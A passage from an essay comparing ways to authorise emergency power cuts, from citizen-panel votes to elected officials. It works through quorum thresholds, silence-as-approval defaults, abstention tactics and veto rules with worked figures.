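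| Time needed | All twelve minutes | Seconds | Several minutes, if someone reaches the official | Up to twelve minutes for a veto, about an hour for a vote to end the cut |
| Power to refuse | A majority can refuse | Only the conditions can prevent a cut | The official can refuse or change the request | The panel can veto or end the cut |
| Removal of the decider | Members rotate, and voters cannot punish them | Regulators can sanction the operator, and voters can replace the legislators | Voters can remove the official at the next election | As for the mandate, except that panel members only rotate |
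| Later review | Can examine the request and briefing, but hardly the voters | Can examine the rules and the operator's conduct | Can question the official | Can question the operator, and compare the panel's votes with the evidence |

The live vote does worst on information and answerability, and it uses all the available time. Unlike the mandate, it lets people outside the control room refuse a particular cut, but an elected official can do that too, and can also ask questions. The mixed design keeps some of that advantage while requiring less of citizens in the first twelve minutes. However, it is the most complicated of the four, and operators under pressure have abandoned much simpler procedures.

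### If too few people answer

Any panel needs a rule for what happens when too few members answer an alarm. Suppose 1,250 members are on duty, as in the earlier calculation, and the law sets a quorum of 450 votes. If each member independently has a 40 per cent chance of replying in time, the panel will miss its quorum in fewer than one alarm in 500. But replies aren't independent, because members tend to sleep at the same hours, and an attacker could choose to strike then. If the chance of a reply drops to 30 per cent at three in the morning, the expected number of replies is 375 and the panel will almost never reach its quorum.

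The default then decides. Suppose the panel reaches its quorum in 80 per cent of alarms and approves the cut in 60 per cent of those. If silence counts as refusal, the operator cuts the power in

0.8 × 0.6 = 48 per cent

of all alarms. If silence counts as approval, the figure is 48 + 20 = 68 per cent. The same citizens have cast the same votes, and a single line in the law has changed the result of one alarm in five.

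Either default lets someone get the outcome they want without persuading anyone. If the default is refusal, an intruder can block the alerts. If it is approval, an operator who expects resistance can send the request in the middle of the night or give members less time to reply.

A quorum can also give members a reason not to vote. Suppose 460 people answer and the cut goes ahead by 250 votes to 210. If 20 of the opponents had not answered, the total would have been 440, which is below the quorum, and under a default of refusal the cut would have been blocked. Campaigners in Italy have used this tactic in referendums that are valid only if at least half of the electorate votes. A better rule would remove this incentive by requiring a majority and at least 226 approvals, however many people reply.

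The veto rule in the mixed design must also account for the response rate. If a veto requires more than half of the members on duty to refuse, a panel with 1,250 on duty needs 626 refusals. Only about 500 people are likely to answer, so the panel could hardly ever veto anything. With 556 paid members and a 90 per cent response rate, 279 refusals would be enough, or 56 per cent of the 500 who answer.

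The right default also depends on what can be undone. If nobody answers an alarm, the law could allow a one-hour power cut that ends unless the panel extends it. A patient whose ventilator battery lasts four hours would survive that cut but not a six-hour one. If restoring power early would let the attack resume, the decision could pass to an elected official, who would have had an hour to find out what was happening.
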